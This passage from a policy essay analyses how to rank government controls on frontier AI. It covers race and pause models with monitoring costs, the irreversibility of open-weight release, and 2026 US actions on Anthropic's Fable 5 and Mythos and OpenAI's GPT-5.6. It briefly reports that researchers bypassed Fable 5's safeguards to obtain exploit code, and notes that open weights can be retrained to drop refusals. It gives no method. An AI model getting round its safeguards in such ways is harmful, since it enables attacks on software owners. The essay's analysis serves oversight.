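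Strict rules in the leading country can increase the danger. When both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. A ceiling on monthly risk in the leading country raises it to 97%, and a lag on the models its developers may use for research, the type of rule Amodei proposes, raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and give the rival time to catch up. Fixing the leader's compute shares at 5% for capability research and 25% for safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the chance to 41%. These figures are illustrative and depend on the assumption that the danger ends in both countries as soon as either one finishes.

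Restricting the rival's chips helps a little. If export controls halved the growth of its research capacity, it would need 13.3 months to catch up with a halted leader instead of 12. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader would raise the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Better protection of algorithms and other secrets could therefore delay the rival longer than tighter chip controls, although Gan does not compare their costs.

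A pause that binds both countries keeps either from falling behind, but each must be able to catch the other cheating. In Gan's example, a country values cooperation at 2.5, a race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If the other side detects the advance in time, the cheating country gets only the value of a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so each country will spend no more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, spending that much gives a 32% chance of detection only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months to find the secret advance.

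Monitors have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. A rival that secretly resumes at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but only 8.6 months after a year's pause and 5.7 after two years. Monitoring therefore becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. If the two countries started with equal compute, the agreement could not begin at this monitoring cost, even if one were still six months behind. Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating without evidence, so these dates are not forecasts. More generally, a cap that limits training but lets chips accumulate becomes harder to enforce every month. Slowing the growth of compute would help, though it would restrict far more companies, including those that only run finished models.

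The proposed international agreement would proceed in stages, from transparency to full restrictions. This resembles the sequence reading of the ladder and has the same drawback, because chips continue to accumulate while governments negotiate the next stage. But it has a better justification than simply trying mild measures first, because counting chips and inspecting data centres early could make later monitoring cheaper. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 31.8.

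## Whether the ranking fits controls on model release

Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, a cap on compute comes too late, and the remaining question is who may use the model. Developers usually widen access in stages. A government can ask, pay, require or forbid at every stage, but only some stages can be reversed, and the intervention ladder doesn't account for this difference.

### Forms of release

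| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and AI agents | Stop using the model or change it | Anything the model has already done outside the company |
| Selected partners | Perhaps a few dozen organisations | Cut off one partner or all of them | What partners have learned, such as lists of software flaws |
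| Public service | Anyone with an account | Block requests, close accounts, add safeguards, withdraw the model | Attack code that customers already have |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough chips | Publish advice or a safer version | The model itself |

A developer can reverse the first three because the model stays on servers the developer controls. Partner access is no longer reversible if the partners receive the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model on request, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

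Withdrawing a model stops further use but doesn't undo earlier use. A customer who has used the hacking model to find 40 flaws in hospital software still knows about them after the developer closes the account. A service also lets the developer improve its safeguards after release. For example, the developer can run a second program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. Anyone with a copy of open weights can run the model without that program, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

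### When a mild measure uses up the strict ones

After a developer publishes the hacking model's weights, officials can still use most of the softer measures. They can monitor attacks, publish warnings and help software owners make repairs. They can also prosecute attackers and ask websites to remove copies, which slows the spread a little. But a compulsory test or a ban on release achieves almost nothing at that point, because the people officials most want to stop may already have the model.

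The earlier decision model assumed that a government could still impose a mandate if a request failed, but a mandate would come too late if the developer had already published the weights. The model used an expected harm of $50 million a month, a mandate that costs $200 million more than a request, and an even chance that the request works. If a failed request leads to publication, and software owners then need three years to make themselves safe, the expected harm from asking first is 0.5 × 36 × $50 million, or $900 million. The request would need about an 89% chance of success to be the better choice. With an even chance, it is better only if the danger would pass within eight months.

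A short compulsory hold leaves officials more options than waiting for an answer does. They can negotiate during a 30-day hold and lift it early, but if the weights are released while they wait, it is too late to order one. The sequence reading of the ladder is therefore a bad rule for open weights, though the justification reading still works.

Lawmakers could avoid much of the conflict by requiring developers to notify officials 30 days before publishing the weights of a frontier model. Officials could ask for a delay in the first two weeks and, if the law allowed it, order one in the last two. A notice requirement restricts developers much less than a ban, and officials could still impose a ban later.

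### Benefits and added risk

Open release has benefits that a service cannot fully match. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can examine the weights directly, small companies can adapt the model cheaply, and a local utility can search its own software for flaws. Users also know that neither the developer nor a government can switch the model off.

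Supporters of open release argue that only added risk should count against it, meaning risk beyond what existing tools already pose. Suppose attackers using existing tools have a 6% chance of causing a $10 billion attack, and the open hacking model would raise that to 7%. The release would add $100 million of expected harm, rather than the $700 million implied by the full 7%. If its benefits are worth $300 million, a ban would do more harm than good. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, used similar reasoning when it advised against restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

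The principle is sound, since a ban cannot prevent what attackers can do anyway. But it should apply to benefits as well. If most hospitals and researchers could get what they need from a service, only the extra value of having the weights counts in favour of publishing them. Small added risks also accumulate, as they do under case-by-case approval. If ten developers each publish a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack, every release may pass, and the chance rises from 6% to 16%.

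The value of a US ban on release also depends on foreign models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so these models' share of all AI use is probably much lower. Still, if a Chinese developer would publish an equally capable model three months later, a US ban would delay access by only three months. That delay could be worthwhile if software owners need twelve weeks for repairs and start at once.

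### From Mythos Preview to the June order

The United States has not yet tested these arguments on open weights, but in 2026 its government tried several ways of controlling models that run on their developers' servers. The first restriction came from a developer, Anthropic, which in April held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Selected partners received it through Project Glasswing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains that they were to strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available.

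Anthropic then wanted to let more companies into the programme, but the White House refused. Anthropic complied, though the blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thinks it unclear whether the White House had any legal power to refuse. The European Union was pressing for access for its own companies, so officials may have refused because they were worried about security or simply annoyed with Europe. Tom's Hardware reported in early June that the programme had grown since April, so either it grew before the refusal or the White House relented.

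Officials were meanwhile drafting an executive order. An early, unsigned draft would have made government review compulsory, and previous drafts gave agencies 90 days with each model, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much milder. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, through which developers could:

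- ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using a classified test of hacking ability;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

The order's 30 days come before a model is released to "other trusted partners", although many news reports say they come before public release, which is a later stage. If a developer gave its partners a month with the model before releasing it publicly, the government could start its review two months before the public got access.

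David Sacks, who had lobbied against the earlier drafts, called the shorter review "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release. He also expected the order to cover only models with a marked jump in hacking ability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order set up what a workable system needs but should have made it compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the remaining gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the dangers.

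### The export directive

On Tuesday 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. (Some accounts, including Mondaq's, give the name Mythos 5 to the April model as well.)

At 5:21pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter cutting off access for every foreign national, including its foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Mondaq reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic later said the order took effect immediately. Both could be true if the order applied at once and officials tolerated a short delay, but the 90-minute figure is less certain than the rest of the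 timeline.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the danger. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

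Judged by added risk, this finding was a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison and had an obvious stake in the result. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that a technique that worked on minor flaws would soon work on serious ones.

The department eased the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June it let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It had also promised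 the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about misuse and a significant amount of compute for official testing. Under the June order, the government could only invite developers to cooperate in such ways.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own assessment was milder. In its tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

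OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June about 20 companies got access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved their participation, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The difference matters because approval implies a veto, whereas sharing a list may only keep officials informed. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

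The framework that the June order called for was ready by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials presented the framework to selected companies. The officials did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so even US allies could not tell whether they might count as trusted partners.

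Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment. During that time, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. This last rule extends the review to internal use, which most proposals for regulating releases leave out. It could also keep a developer from using its best model in its own research for a month.

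Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan describes two opposite worries, that developers of open models may gain because they face fewer obstacles, or that they may lose customers who prefer a model with the government's apparent approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) discussed which models it might cover.

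### Each step as a rung

| Step | Who decided | Legal basis | Test | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview goes only to partners (April) | Anthropic | None needed | Anthropic's own | None needed | None needed |
| No wider access to Mythos (spring) | White House | None known | None published | Unknown | None known |
| Voluntary review (2 June) | President | Executive order | Classified, still to be written | Up to 30 days for a review | None in the order |
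| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Commerce secretary | Export control law | Unpublished | At most 90 minutes, by the reported figure | Ask the department to reconsider, or sue |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 (26 June) | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None; a request | Unpublished | About a month of talks | Refuse, and risk an order |
| Review framework (August) | Several agencies | The June order | Unpublished | Up to 30 days for a review | Unknown |

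The government did not follow the ranking in order. The refusal over Mythos was a request backed by an unstated threat, which is a form of intermediate coercion. The June order then offered developers something close to an enabling measure. Ten days later the directive removed a product from the market, and within two weeks officials were making requests again.

The directive is the only step in the table that rests on a formal legal power, and that power fits it badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence work for listed countries, including Russia and China. But the directive covered every foreign national, and the department did not state in the letter what military intelligence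 use the models made possible.

A more basic question is what Anthropic exported. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of answers and training on them, a method called distillation. That is a real danger, but under the department's own guidance, merely potential access to technology is not a release.

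The law also exempts widely distributed software. Giving the weights privately to a foreign company is probably an export, and it is doubtful whether selling access to a service counts as one, but publishing the weights for everyone may fall outside the rules. Export law therefore gives officials the least power over publication, which nobody can undo.

Appeals are also weak. The 2018 export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court, so a challenger has to argue something narrower, such as that the department exceeded its powers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access. Anthropic, like the chip companies that sell to China, chose not to sue. It negotiated and had its model back a week after Legion filed.

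### Whether a voluntary review is still voluntary

The June order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, and it leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged. The directive therefore did not contradict the order's text, but it changed what a developer risks by declining a review.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, was asked before a House committee in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

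On Saunders's distinction, the review remains voluntary because no law requires it. Giubilini would ask whether refusing is a reasonable option, which depends on how likely a refusal is to lead to a suspension. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review costs a developer $100 million in delay, and that a 19-day suspension of its main model, which earns $40 million a day, would cost $760 million. The developer would do better to accept the review if it thought that refusing carried more than a 13% chance of suspension. After June, a developer with a model as good at hacking as Mythos might well put the chance higher.

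But some of the cooperation was willing. OpenAI had begun discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before the directive, and both it and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the government's AI testing centre, CAISI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI had reason to say this whether or not it was true, because it wanted good relations with the people deciding on its release.

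Anthropic's experience also raises doubts about how well the threat works. Anthropic let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but received the directive anyway. In an enforcement pyramid, cooperation earns milder treatment. If a developer can complete a review and still lose its model three days after release, the review offers little protection. To correct this, the framework could include a promise that a model that has passed review will face an order only if new evidence appears. The Amazon report might have met that condition, but officials would have had to explain what was new about it.

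### The defence and the criticism

The best defence of the directive is that the people protecting important software needed time. An official told Axios that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were stronger, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for a similar reason. The dates fit this explanation fairly well. The June order gave agencies until 2 July to start strengthening federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the controls ended two days before that deadline.

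However, the directive also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it for defence, and none of them got it back for two weeks. They presumably kept Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. But a measure designed only to help defenders would have let the partners keep Mythos 5 and restricted only the public version.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this the worst version of a licensing system. Officials had no formal testing process and no agreed limit, and they acted only after customers had started to rely on the model. The Defense Department had also labelled the model's developer, Anthropic, a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued, so outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were acting out of caution or hostility.

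The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes hostility toward Anthropic a less likely explanation, because officials were restricting another company for the same kind of ability. It doesn't rule hostility out, because Anthropic was ordered to stop serving all customers, while OpenAI was only sent a request and could start with 20.

Kessler denied that the directive was based on a telephone call and said that it followed the government's own assessment of the risks. He also confirmed that no other department had to approve it. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked for the risk assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Their questions included who had tested the model, whether unrestricted open-weight models could do the same, and what would persuade the department to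 lift the controls. A company facing any strict measure should know the answers to these basic questions on the first day.

Some commentators blame the improvisation on a lack of legislation. thezvi thinks governments that fail to prepare reasonable rules end up making worse ones in a hurry. After the refusal over Mythos, Hashim wrote in *Government control of AI has begun* that more such decisions would come and that Congress should act first. Kessler thinks more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

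The argument from missing legislation is convincing about procedure, since a statute could have named the official who decides, set a deadline for giving reasons and provided a quick appeal without predicting anything about AI. It is less convincing about the test for withdrawing a model. Lawmakers writing in 2024 would probably not have specified how serious a bypass must be before a model comes off the market, and developers still have no agreed scale. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting one that would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The administration also created part of the gap, since it had a draft of a compulsory order but chose a voluntary one.

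### Skipping rungs

It is disputed whether officials tried a milder measure first in June. They could not have tried the voluntary framework and seen it fail, because it was not due until August. But an official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement on the day of the directive, and the members of Congress asked whether there had been one. If the official is right, the government tried a mild measure for a few days at most; otherwise, it went straight to the strictest one it had.

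The government may also have had a measure in between. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, a weaker model answers instead. The government could have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to the weaker model until it had fixed the problem. People could still have used Fable 5 for everything else. This might have failed, because Amazon's researchers had found a way to stop the safeguards from recognising such requests. But officials would have lost little by trying it for a few days. At the $50 million a month in the earlier example, three more days of exposure would have added about $5 million in expected harm. The directive, by contrast, cut off a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

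Starting with a milder measure is easier to defend for a public service than for open weights, because the developer can withdraw the model as soon as a request fails. The government's mistakes are also easier to correct. The directive, whether or not it was a mistake, lasted less than three weeks.

Nobody can tell from these events whether the directive prevented an attack. Attackers might have used the bypass that month, or they might have ignored it because weaker models were just as useful. It is also unclear how OpenAI would have answered the request if Fable 5 had still been online. There were only two companies and one administration, which was already in a dispute with one of them, so the effect of the threat can't be separated from the other differences between the two cases.

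The sequence also includes no open-weight release. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people could have downloaded them for three days before the letter of 12 June arrived, and a new safeguard would have protected only people who chose to install it. From what Nolan's sources describe, the August framework would not have covered that release either.
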